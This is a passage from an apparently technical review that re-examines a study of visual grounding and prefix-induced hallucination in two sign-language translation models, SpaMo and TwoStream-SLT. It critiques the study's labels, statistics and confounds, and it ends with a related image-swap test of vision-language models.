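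The lowest tenth was not always the better choice. For TwoStream-SLT on CSL-Daily, the plain average had a rank correlation of −0.43 with CHAIR, compared with −0.24 for the lowest tenth. The main results give −0.43 for this combination, so they don't use the same pooling rule throughout.

### How well reliability detects hallucinations

To test the measure, Hamidullah and colleagues used it to train a classifier that predicts whether an output contains a hallucination. They compared this classifier with others based on text signals, such as the model's confidence in the words it generated, and with one that combined the measure and the text signals.

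AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hallucinated output a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-hallucinated one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The text-only column shows the best of three signals.

| Model and dataset | AUC, grounding only | AUC, text only | AUC, combined | Accuracy, grounding only | Accuracy, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoStream-SLT, CSL-Daily | 0.803 | 0.729 | 0.865 | 96.3% | 75.3% |
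| SpaMo, CSL-Daily | 0.951 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 97.0% | 88.3% |
| TwoStream-SLT, PHOENIX-2014T | 0.827 | 0.639 | 0.899 | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| SpaMo, PHOENIX-2014T | 0.918 | 0.926 | 0.940 | 93.8% | 87.2% |

The grounding signals helped most for TwoStream-SLT. For SpaMo, the grounding signals alone did slightly worse than the best text signal, and combining the two helped only a little. A tester deciding which SpaMo translations to distrust could therefore get nearly the same ranking from the model's own confidence, without running the extra passes.

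The high accuracy figures depend on how common hallucinations are in the data. The researchers counted any output with a CHAIR score above zero as hallucinated, so one unusual synonym was enough to qualify. If 97 per cent of outputs meet that definition, a program that labels every output hallucinated is 97 per cent accurate.

The paper doesn't give the percentage of outputs that counted as hallucinated, but its average precision scores suggest that it is very high. Average precision measures how many of the outputs that a classifier ranks as most risky are hallucinated, and a random ranking scores about the same as the overall share of hallucinated outputs. For TwoStream-SLT on CSL-Daily, the weakest text signal had an AUC of only 0.609 but an average precision of 0.980, which is hard to explain unless well over 90 per cent of the outputs counted as hallucinated.

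The combined classifier's results support the same conclusion. On CSL-Daily, it had a higher AUC for TwoStream-SLT's outputs than the grounding-only classifier, but its accuracy was 21 percentage points lower. That could happen if the grounding-only classifier labeled nearly every output as hallucinated. AUC is the safer measure because it doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are.

Defining hallucination differently gives a very different rate. Yazdani and colleagues used a language model to compare 642 PHOENIX-2014T outputs from each translation model with the references and grade the hallucinations by severity.

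| Model | None | Small | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaMo | 204 | 231 | 138 | 69 |
| TwoStream-SLT | 296 | 228 | 94 | 24 |

By this count, 68 per cent of SpaMo's outputs and 54 per cent of TwoStream-SLT's contain some hallucination. If only partial and full hallucinations count, the figures fall to 32 and 18 per cent. A detector should be tested at more than one of these thresholds, because a missing synonym matters much less than a forecast for the wrong region.

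Both definitions also rely on the reference. The high AUCs show that the measure can predict when an output's words will differ from the reference, but nobody who knows the sign languages checked whether the words it marks as ungrounded were missing from the videos.

### Reliability when the video gets worse

If reliability measures how much a model uses the video, it should fall as the video becomes less informative. Hamidullah and colleagues tested this by dropping frames from PHOENIX-2014T videos and adding noise to the visual features of CSL-Daily videos.

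| Frames dropped (PHOENIX-2014T) | Reliability | CHAIR |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 40% | 0.39 | 0.55 |

| Noise level (CSL-Daily) | Reliability | CHAIR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.66 |

Reliability was slightly higher with 40 per cent of the frames missing than with 1 per cent. This may be a weak test, because CHAIR barely changed until the last step and the remaining frames may have been enough. The noise experiment doesn't have this weakness, because CHAIR rose steadily from 0.53 to 0.66. Reliability in that experiment fell at first and then stayed between 0.36 and 0.39.

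The researchers say they trained the reliability measure to rank outputs by risk, not to give calibrated values. This may be why it can separate good and bad outputs from the same videos but responds so little when all the videos get worse. Because its values are uncalibrated, the measure can't support statements such as "the prefix reduced visual grounding by 20 per cent".

### Applying the measure to injected outputs

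The study doesn't report reliability for its injected outputs, so the evidence that these models lost visual grounding after a false prefix comes only from the text. To calculate reliability, a tester would have to keep the forced tokens in all three passes, because later tokens depend on them, but should exclude their scores from the sentence score. In a 20-token output, the lowest-scoring tenth is two tokens, so if "am tag" is two tokens long and the video gives it little support, the sentence score could reflect only the injected words.

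The trained weights might not suit injected outputs either, since they were learned from sentences that the models began themselves. The log-probability margin has no trained weights, so it is the better starting point. For the Alpine forecast, a tester could compare the margins of "nachmittagsstunden" and "nachtstunden" after "ab den". If the first were negative and the second positive, the video would still favour the night, but the prefix would have outweighed it. If both were close to zero, the video would have had almost no influence on the choice.

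## The published comparison of gloss-free and gloss-based models

Hamidullah and colleagues injected two German openings, "am tag" (during the day) and "ab den" (from the), and printed nine outputs from each model. They labeled the gloss-free SpaMo as fooled by the prefix in eight of nine cases and the gloss-based TwoStream-SLT in two of nine. The comparison relies on the output text because there are no reliability scores for the injected outputs.

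The researchers conclude that gloss-free models often continue an injected prefix with fluent text that follows the language prior, while gloss-based models tend to ignore the prefix or quickly return to what the video shows. They take this as support for their broader claim that language priors dominate in gloss-free models.

The experiment is a small part of Hamidullah and colleagues' work. The paper gives no failure rate for a larger sample, the abstract doesn't mention injection, and they left the test out of their slides for ICLR 2026, the conference that accepted the paper.

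### The eighteen outputs

The outputs come from six weather forecasts. The short names in the first column are only for convenience.

| Forecast | What the reference says | Prefixes given to SpaMo | Prefix given to TwoStream-SLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alps | Rain and snow ease in the Alps at night, with showers in the north and northeast and clear skies elsewhere | am tag, ab den | ab den |
| Thursday | Rain in the north and a mix of sun and cloud in the south on Thursday, with similar weather on Friday | am tag, ab den | ab den |
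| Snow | A strong low brings heavy snow and some freezing rain from the morning hours | am tag, ab den | ab den |
| Low pressure | Low pressure determines the weather over the next few days | none | am tag |
| Clouds | Many clouds, with repeated showers and thunderstorms, some of them heavy | none | am tag |
| Wind | Mostly a weak wind from varying directions, with strong gusts in showers and thunderstorms | none | am tag |

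The researchers ran "am tag" with both beam search and greedy decoding, giving six outputs per model. For "ab den" they printed only the beam search outputs, three per model. The next table shows how the beam search outputs start after "am tag". The translations keep the German word order, which matters later.

| Model | Forecast | Start of the output | Word for word | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
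| SpaMo | Alps | am tag lässt der regen und schneefall | during the day eases the rain and snowfall | Fooled |
| SpaMo | Thursday | am tag regnet es an den küsten | during the day rains it on the coasts | Fooled |
| SpaMo | Snow | am tag fließt von norden kühlere luft | during the day flows from the north cooler air | Fooled |
| TwoStream-SLT | Low pressure | am tag tiefer luftdruck bestimmt unser wetter | during the day low pressure determines our weather | Not fooled |
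| TwoStream-SLT | Clouds | am tag dazu gibt es viele wolken | during the day in addition there are many clouds | Not fooled |
| TwoStream-SLT | Wind | am tag schwacher bis mäßiger an der see | during the day weak to moderate at the sea | Not fooled |

What follows is not the paper's own analysis. It is a re-reading of the printed outputs against the reference translations, without the videos.

### Only three videos in common

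As mentioned earlier, the two models had only three videos in common, all with "ab den".

| Forecast | SpaMo | TwoStream-SLT | Label for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alps | ab den nachmittagsstunden lässt der regen oder schnee (from the afternoon hours eases the rain or snow) | ab den regen und schneefälle lassen die alpen (from the rain and snowfalls ease the Alps) | Fooled |
| Thursday | ab den donnerstags regnet es an den küsten (from the on-Thursdays rains it on the coasts) | ab den am donnerstag regnet es (from the on Thursday rains it) | Fooled |
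| Snow | ab den nachmittagsstunden erreicht uns dann ein tief (from the afternoon hours reaches us then a low) | ab den ein kräftiges tief über der nordsee bringt uns (from the a strong low over the North Sea brings us) | Not fooled |

The models have identical labels on all three, so the difference between eight and two comes entirely from the "am tag" outputs. The choice of videos for those outputs might explain it.

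| Cases counted | SpaMo fooled | TwoStream-SLT fooled |
|---|---|---|
| All printed outputs | 8 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Each combination of prefix and video once | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| "Am tag" only, different videos | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| "Ab den" only, same videos | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Counting greedy and beam outputs separately also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples, gives a p-value of 0.015 for 8 of 9 against 2 of 9. Counting each combination of prefix and video once raises it to 0.24. Even this overstates the evidence, because SpaMo's six combinations come from only three videos. No test can correct for the unexplained choice of examples. According to *Better Sign Language Translation with STMC-Transformer* (2020), PHOENIX-2014T has 642 test items and 519 development items, so many more videos were available.

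The two contrasting examples in the paper's main text have the same problem. Hamidullah and colleagues quote SpaMo on the Alps forecast, where it is labelled "fooled", and TwoStream-SLT on the snow forecast, where it is labelled "not fooled". If they had quoted each model on the other forecast, the same table would have supported the opposite conclusion.

The paper's English translation of the TwoStream-SLT example adds to the contrast. It leaves out the injected words "ab den" and starts with "a strong low over the North Sea", so it reads as a normal sentence. The German output still begins with "ab den", which doesn't fit. The appendix translates the output more literally, beginning with "From".

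### Whether the prefix was false

For five of the six forecasts, the reference does not contradict "am tag". Thursday's weather can happen during the day, and snow that starts in the morning can continue through the day. The low-pressure forecast covers several days, and the cloud and wind forecasts include no time. Only the Alps forecast, in which the rain and snow ease at night, conflicts with the prefix. The researchers tested "am tag" on that forecast only with SpaMo.

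TwoStream-SLT therefore never received "am tag" for a forecast whose reference contradicts it. If it had written "am tag bestimmt tiefer luftdruck unser wetter", it would have integrated the prefix perfectly without contradicting the reference. Its six "not fooled" labels can't show how it handles a false claim about the time of day.

For the cloud forecast, there is some evidence besides the newsreader's sentence. *SignX* (2025), a sign recognition study, prints a gloss sequence that appears to belong to the same video: ES-BEDEUTET VIEL WOLKE UND KOENNEN REGEN GEWITTER (it-means many cloud and can rain thunderstorm). It includes no sign for day or night. Another forecast's glosses in the same paper begin with TAG (day), so the annotators recorded that sign at least sometimes. If the first sequence does belong to this video, "am tag" would add a detail that the signer didn't give, but wouldn't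 contradict anything.

In the snow forecast, the reference contains "ab den morgenstunden" (from the morning hours), so the injected prefix "ab den" was a correct start to the time phrase rather than a misleading one. A model that received it could have continued with exactly the right word.

### Greedy and beam outputs after "am tag"

The decoding method changed none of the labels after "am tag". Two of TwoStream-SLT's three outputs were also identical word for word under both methods. SpaMo's wording changed on all three forecasts, but neither method was consistently closer to the reference.

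On the Alps forecast, beam search was closer to the reference, which mentions occasional showers in the north and northeast. It gave "etwas regen" (some rain) for the east and north, where greedy decoding gave heavy rain. On the snow forecast, greedy decoding was closer because it kept the low-pressure system, although it had the low crossing northern Germany. Beam search replaced the low with cooler air from the north. Both methods omitted the freezing rain.

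Both SpaMo outputs for the Alps forecast say that the rain and snow ease during the day, and neither goes on to mention the night. The outputs don't show whether a sentence with that correction was less probable or the search missed it. The researchers printed "ab den" only with beam search, so there is no comparison of the two methods on videos that both models translated.

### German word order as a second test

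The models can be compared by word order, which doesn't depend on the "fooled" labels. German puts the finite verb (the form that agrees with the subject) second in a main clause, so the verb must come directly after an opening such as "am tag". For example, a PHOENIX-2014T reference in *Gloss-free Sign Language Translation* (2023) reads "am tag wechseln sonne und wolken einander ab", or word for word, "during the day alternate sun and clouds".

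SpaMo put a finite verb directly after "am tag" in all six outputs, while TwoStream-SLT did so in none. In five of its six outputs, TwoStream-SLT started a new clause after the injected words, as if those words weren't there. The low-pressure output examined earlier is correct without "am tag" in front of it, and so are "dazu gibt es viele wolken" and, from the wind forecast under greedy decoding, "der wind weht schwach bis mäßig" (the wind blows weak to moderate).

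The sixth output, for the wind forecast under beam search, is harder to classify because it has no verb, and forecasters often leave out the verb. For example, *FEA-SLT* (2026), a paper on a translator that uses facial expressions, includes the reference "am tag vor allem im norden regen" (during the day, rain especially in the north).

*An Efficient Sign Language Translation Using Spatial Configuration and Motion Dynamics* (2024), which introduced SpaMo, reports a similar phrase about wind from another gloss-free model, GFSLT-VLP. That model's output was "abgesehen von gewitterböen schwacher bis mäßiger an den küsten auch frischer wind", meaning that apart from thunderstorm gusts, the wind is weak to moderate and fresher on the coasts. "Am tag schwacher bis mäßiger an der see teilweise frischer wind" has the same structure, so it may be a normal continuation of the prefix.

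TwoStream-SLT's restarts break German word order after a supplied opening, but the model can follow that order when it generates the opening itself. Hamidullah and colleagues print one of its ordinary translations, "dann kommen zum teil kräftige schneefälle auf" (then some heavy snowfalls develop), which has the verb in the right place after "dann". The restarts therefore do not come from a general inability to use German word order.

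The same difference appears on the three shared videos. SpaMo completed "ab den" with "nachmittagsstunden" on two of them, and the verb followed immediately. On the Thursday forecast it wrote "ab den donnerstags", which is ungrammatical because "donnerstags" is an adverb meaning "on Thursdays". But the verb still came next, so SpaMo used the prefix as part of its sentence. It makes similar mistakes without injection. One output in its paper begins "abseits der gewittern weht der wind" (away from the thunderstorms blows the wind), with the wrong form of "gewitter" but the right word order.

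TwoStream-SLT restarted with "am donnerstag" on the Thursday forecast and with "ein kräftiges tief" on the snow forecast. Its Alps output is less clear because the verb follows "ab den regen und schneefälle", which could be a failed attempt to complete the phrase. A restart is more likely because "ab den" would require "schneefällen", while "schneefälle" is the right form for the subject of a new sentence. The reference also starts with rain and snow as its subject.

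On this reading, SpaMo integrated the prefix at least partly on all three shared videos and TwoStream-SLT on none. Three videos are too few for a significant result, but the difference is consistent. The rule about the verb also applies regardless of the forecast's content, so using different videos for "am tag" matters less for comparing word order than for comparing content. The printed cases therefore support a difference in prefix integration better than a difference in content override.

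A model can start a new sentence without returning to the video, though. For the wind forecast, TwoStream-SLT predicted wind from the south to southwest and stormy gusts in the northwest, whereas the reference describes a mostly weak wind from varying directions. The prefix may not have caused these mistakes, because in an ordinary translation of another forecast, TwoStream-SLT also added a wind from the south to southeast that the reference doesn't mention. Even so, an output with an invented wind direction is weak evidence that the model has realigned with the video. "Der wind weht schwach bis mäßig" is also a stock phrase that a decoder might produce with no video at all.

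### Labels that are open to doubt

The paper defines "fooled" in a single sentence and mentions no second annotator. Two of the six "ab den" labels are particularly hard to reconcile with that definition.

For the snow forecast, SpaMo's output has a low arriving "ab den nachmittagsstunden" (from the afternoon hours), while in the reference the snow starts in the morning hours. This output is labelled "not fooled". For the Alps forecast, SpaMo's output has the same phrase where the reference has "in der nacht" (in the night), and it is labelled "fooled". Both outputs get the time wrong and keep most of the other content, so it is hard to see why their labels differ.

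One possible reason is that the reference for the snow forecast also contains "ab den", so the labeller may have decided that the prefix wasn't misleading. That would explain why both models are labelled "not fooled" there. The labeller may also have known that the morning was missing from the signing, since Müller and colleagues report that the interpreters sometimes left things out. The afternoon would then be an unsupported addition instead of a contradiction, but still not a correct translation.

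The other doubtful label is the one given to TwoStream-SLT on the Thursday forecast. The model abandoned "ab den", restarted with "am donnerstag", the reference's opening words, and predicted rain and similar weather on Friday. It was less accurate about the regions, giving the northwestern half instead of the northern half and adding the coasts, but it did not obviously follow the prefix. The same kind of restart on the snow forecast was labeled "not fooled".

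If both labels were changed, SpaMo would be fooled on all three shared videos and TwoStream-SLT on one. This would support the researchers' conclusion, so the doubtful labels do not necessarily exaggerate the difference between the models. But the models' results would differ on only two videos, and McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.5.

The reference for the Thursday forecast may be incomplete. It doesn't mention the coasts, but both models' outputs do, and SpaMo's does after either prefix. The signer may have indicated the coasts, or both models may have learned that forecasts of rain in the north often mention them. Someone would have to watch the video to find out.

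The Alps forecast raises a similar question about the time of day. TwoStream-SLT restarted its sentence, so the grammar of "ab den" did not prevent it from writing "in der nacht" (in the night), but it wrote "im laufe des tages" (in the course of the day). This suggests that the models might make this mistake even without an injected prefix, perhaps because the sign for night is hard to see or missing. However, the same output ends with "sonst zeigen sich auch die sterne" (elsewhere the stars also appear), which makes sense only at night, so some information about the night may have reached the decoder without correcting the earlier phrase.

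A run without injection would help to separate these explanations. *FEA-SLT* shows that SpaMo can mention the night without injection. It includes SpaMo's translation of another forecast, in which showers and thunderstorms develop "in der nacht", as in the reference. But this doesn't show what SpaMo would have written for the Alps without injection.

### The evidence in the researchers' favour

The shared videos offer some support for the published conclusion when their content is compared instead of their labels. On the snow forecast, TwoStream-SLT gave the time as "ab morgen früh" (from early tomorrow), which is much closer to the reference than SpaMo's afternoon. It made a smaller mistake by placing the low over the "nordsee" (North Sea), while the reference has "nordmeer", which normally means the Norwegian Sea. The paper's English translations use "North Sea" for both.

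TwoStream-SLT also did better on the Thursday forecast. SpaMo dropped Friday and added "vorsicht wegen glätte" (watch out for ice), a warning with no basis in the reference. Neither of SpaMo's outputs for the same video after "am tag" included this warning, so the choice of prefix may have influenced it. The Alps forecast was the only one where both models clearly got the main event wrong.

SpaMo's repeated use of "nachmittagsstunden" is perhaps the best evidence for a strong language prior. The references say night in one case and morning in the other, but the model wrote "afternoon" after "ab den" both times. On the snow forecast, the correct "morgenstunden" would have been just as grammatical. A simple explanation is that "nachmittagsstunden" is SpaMo's preferred continuation of "ab den" and that the video had too little influence to change it. One could test this by giving the decoder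 "ab den" with no video and checking whether "nachmittagsstunden" is still the most likely next word.

The researchers also compare the models' ordinary translations of eight other forecasts. They judge TwoStream-SLT's translation correct or adequate in four cases and SpaMo's in one. One forecast was for 13 degrees, and 21 degrees on the upper Rhine. SpaMo kept the first temperature but moved it to the Baltic coast, and it replaced the second with 11 degrees in Upper Franconia. TwoStream-SLT kept both temperatures and the upper Rhine. These examples may also be selective, but both models translated the same videos.

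Judging by the BLEU scores and hallucination counts from Yazdani and colleagues, TwoStream-SLT translates PHOENIX-2014T better even without an injected prefix. This could also explain the injection results, because the model would probably make fewer mistakes after a prefix even if the prefix affected both models equally. Showing that it resists content override better would require a larger advantage after a false prefix than in clean runs of the same videos.

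## What explains the differences between models

In the printed injection cases, SpaMo usually built its sentence around the forced opening, while TwoStream-SLT usually started again. Hamidullah and colleagues attribute this difference to gloss supervision. They think a model trained on labels for individual signs stays closer to the video, so a few false words affect it less. But the two translators also differ in language model, visual encoder, tokenisation and translation quality, any of which could produce the same pattern.

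### Token-level evidence for gloss supervision

Hamidullah and colleagues compared the two translators token by token on both datasets to explain why gloss-free models hallucinate more. They injected no prefixes here, so the comparison is about general reliance on text.

| Signal | SpaMo (gloss-free) | TwoStream-SLT (gloss-based) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state angle | About 0.20–0.35 | About 0.55–0.70 |
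| Log-probability margin | Mostly low, especially on CSL-Daily | More tokens with high margins |
| Confidence in the chosen token | Mostly very high | More tokens with low confidence |

Removing the video rotated the decoder's internal state by about 36–63 degrees in SpaMo and 99–126 degrees in TwoStream-SLT. Tokens with a small angle, a low margin and high confidence were far more common in SpaMo. This pattern would be expected if SpaMo often relied on the preceding words rather than the video.

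However, an angle in one network is hard to compare with an angle in another. Suppose removing the video replaces one part of the state with another of the same length at right angles to it. If the state contains nothing else, the angle is 90 degrees, or 0.50. If the states with and without video also share a component twice as long as that part, the angle is only 37 degrees, or 0.20, although the video made the same difference. The size of this shared component may differ between SpaMo's and TwoStream-SLT's language models. Measuring the angle between the states for unrelated sentences in each model would provide a baseline.

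The angle is also a doubtful guide to accuracy, given its small negative weight in the reliability score.

Tokenisation affects the margins. If a model splits a word $w$ into pieces $w_1,\dots,w_m$, the word's margin over the no-video run is the sum of the margins of its pieces:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{vid}}(w)}{p_0(w)}=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\frac{p_{\text{vid}}(w_j\mid w_{<j})}{p_0(w_j\mid w_{<j})}$$

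Each probability also depends on the preceding words. Suppose a model that treats "nachmittagsstunden" (afternoon hours) as one token has a margin of 3.0 for it. A model that splits the word into three pieces might have margins of 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1, because the end of the word is easy to guess from its beginning. The second model then has two confident, low-margin tokens, even though both models used the video equally. Hamidullah and colleagues mention the difference in tokenisation when they interpret these results, but they do not correct for it. Adding up the margins within each word before comparing the models would correct for this difference.

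Isolating the effect of gloss supervision requires training the same network twice, once with gloss labels and once without, and changing nothing else. Both versions would be tested with the same injected prefixes and, for comparison, with no injected prefix. A more detailed experiment could supply glosses for none, a quarter, half or all of the training videos. If gloss supervision protects against false prefixes, content override should become rarer as the share of labelled videos grows.

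### What Proposition 1 assumes

Hamidullah and colleagues also offer a mathematical proof, based on four premises, that gloss-free training increases hallucinations. For a single token, let $H=1$ mean that the token is hallucinated, $W=1$ that the model made weak use of the video, and $G=1$ that the model had gloss-free training. Weak use could mean, for example, that the token's reliability score is below some threshold.

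| Premise | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | $\Pr(H{=}1)>0$ | Hallucinations sometimes occur |
| A2 | $\Pr(H{=}1\mid W{=}1)>\Pr(H{=}1\mid W{=}0)$ | They are more common when the model makes weak use of the video |
| A3 | $\Pr(W{=}1\mid G{=}1)>\Pr(W{=}1\mid G{=}0)$ | Weak use is more common after gloss-free training |
| A4 | $H\perp G\mid W$ | Once $W$ is known, the type of training makes no further difference to hallucination |

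Because of A4, the hallucination rate of each type of model is an average of the same two rates, weighted by how often that type makes weak or strong use of the video. Subtracting one average from the other gives Proposition 1:

$$\begin{aligned}&\Pr(H{=}1\mid G{=}1)-\Pr(H{=}1\mid G{=}0)\\&=\big[\Pr(H{=}1\mid W{=}1)-\Pr(H{=}1\mid W{=}0)\big]\\&\quad\times\big[\Pr(W{=}1\mid G{=}1)-\Pr(W{=}1\mid G{=}0)\big]>0\end{aligned}$$

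Suppose that both models hallucinate half of their weakly grounded tokens and a tenth of the others. If 60 per cent of a gloss-free model's tokens are weakly grounded, compared with 30 per cent of a gloss-based model's, the gloss-free model's hallucination rate is higher by $0.4\times0.3$, or 12 percentage points.

The algebra is correct, but premise A3 already contains the disputed claim that gloss-free training weakens visual use. The proof doesn't support A3, so the evidence for it has to come from the token-level comparison, which involves one model of each type.

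A2 has some empirical support, since outputs with lower reliability scores had higher CHAIR scores. But the researchers trained the reliability weights to predict CHAIR, so if a low reliability score defines weak use, part of the relationship in A2 is built into the definition.

A4 is doubtful because a model can depend heavily on the video and still misread it. For instance, a translation model might confuse the signs for two wind directions. Gloss training could reduce such mistakes without changing how much the decoder relies on the video. The study also provides weak evidence against A4. Reliability weights learned from one type of model worked less well on the other, and the drop was larger than when the researchers changed only the dataset. The same signals may therefore indicate different hallucination risks in the two models.

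Even if all four premises were true, the proof would not show that gloss supervision is the cause, because the only gloss-free translator in these experiments is also the only one that uses a language model from the T5 family. If "gloss-free" were replaced with "T5-based", each premise would be as true or false as before, and the same proof would then show that T5 models hallucinate more. The proof also concerns hallucinations in general and has no term for a false prefix. The paper's second version, which replaces the weak-or-strong distinction with a continuous reliability score, makes equivalent assumptions.

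### How SpaMo and TwoStream-SLT differ

*An Efficient Gloss-Free Sign Language Translation Using Spatial Configurations and Motion Dynamics* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2024) describes SpaMo's design. *Two-Stream Network for Sign Language Recognition and Translation* (Chen, Zuo and colleagues, 2022) describes TwoStream-SLT's.

| | SpaMo | TwoStream-SLT |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Flan-T5-XL for German, mT0-XL for Chinese | mBART-large-cc25 for both, in three copies |
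| Size of language model | 3 billion parameters for German, 3.5 billion for Chinese | About 0.7 billion per copy |
| Language pre-training | General text, then tasks with written instructions | General text in 25 languages |
| Fine-tuning of language model | Small added matrices (LoRA), 22.7 million parameters for German | The whole translation network |
| Tokens | Pieces of words | Mostly whole words, according to Hamidullah and colleagues |
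| Visual encoder | CLIP for single frames, VideoMAE for 16-frame clips | Two S3D networks, one for video and one for body keypoints |
| Visual pre-training | General images and videos | Action videos, then gloss recognition |
| Labels for the sign videos | Sentences | Glosses and sentences |
| Training videos | 7,096 German, 18,401 Chinese | The same |
| BLEU-4, PHOENIX-2014T | 24.32 | 28.95 |
| BLEU-4, CSL-Daily | 20.55 | 25.79 |

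The two designs share almost nothing except the number of sign videos. The difference in tokenisation needs checking, because mBART's standard tokeniser also splits text into pieces of words.

SpaMo trains an adapter that combines the frame and clip features and converts them into vectors the language model can read, but it never trains its visual encoders on signing. During a warm-up phase, the adapter learns to place each video's vectors close to those of its translation and far from those of other translations. This warm-up trains SpaMo to connect video to words, but only at the level of whole sentences.

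This training seems to produce something similar to glosses. Hwang and colleagues looked up the word nearest to each visual vector in the language model's own vocabulary. For a video with the glosses NORDWEST FREUNDLICH (northwest, pleasant), the nearest words included both glosses, "sonst" (otherwise) and the English word "sturdy". This is one of three examples in the paper, and the decoder may not use a word just because a vector is close to it. But the example makes it harder to argue that a gloss-free model has no link between signs and words.

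TwoStream-SLT has advantages that do not come from gloss labels. One of its two encoders receives the positions of 79 points on the hands, face and upper body, which a separate program detects in every frame. On PHOENIX-2014T, the word error rate for recognising glosses was 22.42 per cent with the video stream alone and 19.32 per cent with both streams, though both versions learned from the same glosses.

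The published TwoStream-SLT also combines the predictions of three translation networks, each connected to different visual features. If a false prefix caused an error in one network, the other two could correct it. But all three receive the same prefix, so they might fail together. Testing each network separately with the same injected prefixes would show whether combining them affects resistance.

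### The effect of a stronger language model

A stronger language model could make a translator better at fitting a prefix into a sentence, but also more likely to follow the prefix over the visual evidence. After "am tag" (during the day), a strong German language model gives almost all its probability to a finite verb, because the grammar requires one, so it would continue the sentence. A weaker model might leave enough probability for a new opening, such as "der wind weht" (the wind blows), that it would start a new sentence instead.

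The effect on content depends on the language model's learned expectations. In the earlier example, the video favoured "night" by 8 to 1, but the language prior favoured "afternoon" by 20 to 1, so "afternoon" was more probable overall. A weaker language model that has not learned the stock phrase might favour "afternoon" by only 3 to 1 after "ab den" (from the), and "night" would then have a probability of 73 per cent.

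But a stronger language model also has more ways to finish a sentence truthfully, such as continuing "ab den" with "nachtstunden" (night hours). A model that is better at German is therefore more likely to integrate the prefix, but content override should increase only if its language prior is wrong about the fact in question.

Hwang and colleagues replaced SpaMo's language model while keeping the rest of the system, and measured translation quality on PHOENIX-2014T.

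| Language model | Total parameters | Trained parameters | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-trained weights | 60.5 million | 60.5 million | 6.35 |
| mBART-L | 680 million | 680 million | 10.94 |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 32.4 million | 13.86 |
| mT0-XL | 3.5 billion | 23.5 million | 24.23 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 3 billion | 22.7 million | 24.32 |

Among the pre-trained models, changing the language model made a difference of up to 13 points, almost three times the gap between SpaMo and TwoStream-SLT on this dataset. Size alone does not explain this, since the largest model, Llama-2, did much worse than both T5-type models. mBART-L reached only 10.94 here, but the same type of language model helps TwoStream-SLT reach 28.95, so its performance evidently depends on the visual input it receives and how the system is trained.

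These five versions would be a good starting point for an injection experiment because they share the same visual design. Testers could give each the same prefixes and score integration and override separately. If SpaMo with mBART-L also restarted after "am tag", the restarts in TwoStream-SLT would probably come more from its language model than from its glosses.

The developers trained all of mBART-L's parameters but less than 1 per cent of those in the T5-type models. With only 7,096 training sentences, full training could make a model return to familiar forecast openings whatever comes before them. Restarts would then suggest memorised sentences rather than attention to the video. Training mBART-L with LoRA, like the T5-type models, would test this.

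### Weak generalisation to new signers

A false prefix overrides the video more easily when the model understands the signing poorly. In *Rethinking Sign Language Translation*, Artiaga, Kamila and colleagues (2025) tested this understanding by training models on some signers and evaluating them on others. In the usual split of PHOENIX-2014T, the same people appear in the training and test videos.

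| Model | BLEU-4, usual division | BLEU-4, new signers | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFSLT-VLP | 21.44 | 3.59 | 17% |
| SignCL | 22.74 | 3.66 | 16% |
| GASLT | 15.74 | 8.26 | 52% |

When tested on new signers, GFSLT-VLP scores closer to what other gloss-free models get on pure noise (about 1) than to its own usual result. Much of what it learned about the video apparently applied only to the signers in its training data. Holding out signers can also leave less training data, which would explain some of the drop.

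Artiaga and colleagues describe all three models as gloss-free, but Hwang and colleagues call GASLT "weakly gloss-free" because its visual features come from an encoder trained to recognise signs. GASLT scored lowest on familiar signers and highest on new ones. This fits the idea that sign labels help a model learn the signs themselves, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one model, which also differs from the others in other ways. The comparison did not include a fully gloss-based translator such as TwoStream-SLT.

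A further problem with CSL-Daily is that the usual split can put the same sentence in both the training and test data, because many sentences were recorded by more than one signer. A model can then score well by recognising only part of the signing and recalling the sentence from training. A model that does this would probably also be vulnerable to a prefix that starts a different training sentence.

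The signer experiment did not inject prefixes into any of these models, but its results suggest a way to test what causes override. Researchers could inject the same false openings while the models translate videos of familiar and unfamiliar signers. If weak visual understanding is the cause, override should be more frequent with unfamiliar signers, and the gap should be smaller in models that generalise well. TwoStream-SLT might do comparatively well, since Chen and colleagues added keypoints partly because earlier models failed when the signer or the background changed.

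### False reasoning as a long prefix

Chatbots that accept images provide a much larger direct test of what happens when the text at the start of an answer conflicts with the picture. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, let a model reason about an image and then replaced the image. Their method, VisualSwap, works as follows:

1. The model receives image $I_a$ and question $Q$, and writes its reasoning $R_a$.
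2. The researchers add a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the end of $R_a$.
3. They replace $I_a$ with a similar image $I_b$ that has a different correct answer.
4. The model continues its answer from there.

Relative to the second image, $R_a$ is an injected prefix. It is much longer than "am tag", is in the model's own style, and ends with a remark that invites a correction.

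The test uses 800 image pairs, 200 from each of four sets of mathematical and specialist questions. People used an image generator to make small changes to details such as the values in a diagram, while keeping the size and layout the same. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for all 15 models. "Instruct" models answer fairly directly, while "thinking" models have extra training to write long reasoning before answering.

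| Model | Type | No swap | After swap | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Instruct | 69.1 | 46.6 | 22.5 |
| | Thinking | 76.0 | 36.6 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Instruct | 79.6 | 61.8 | 17.9 |
| | Thinking | 84.9 | 36.6 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Instruct | 70.5 | 49.6 | 20.9 |
| | Thinking | 81.1 | 26.6 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | Instruct | 81.1 | 61.3 | 19.9 |
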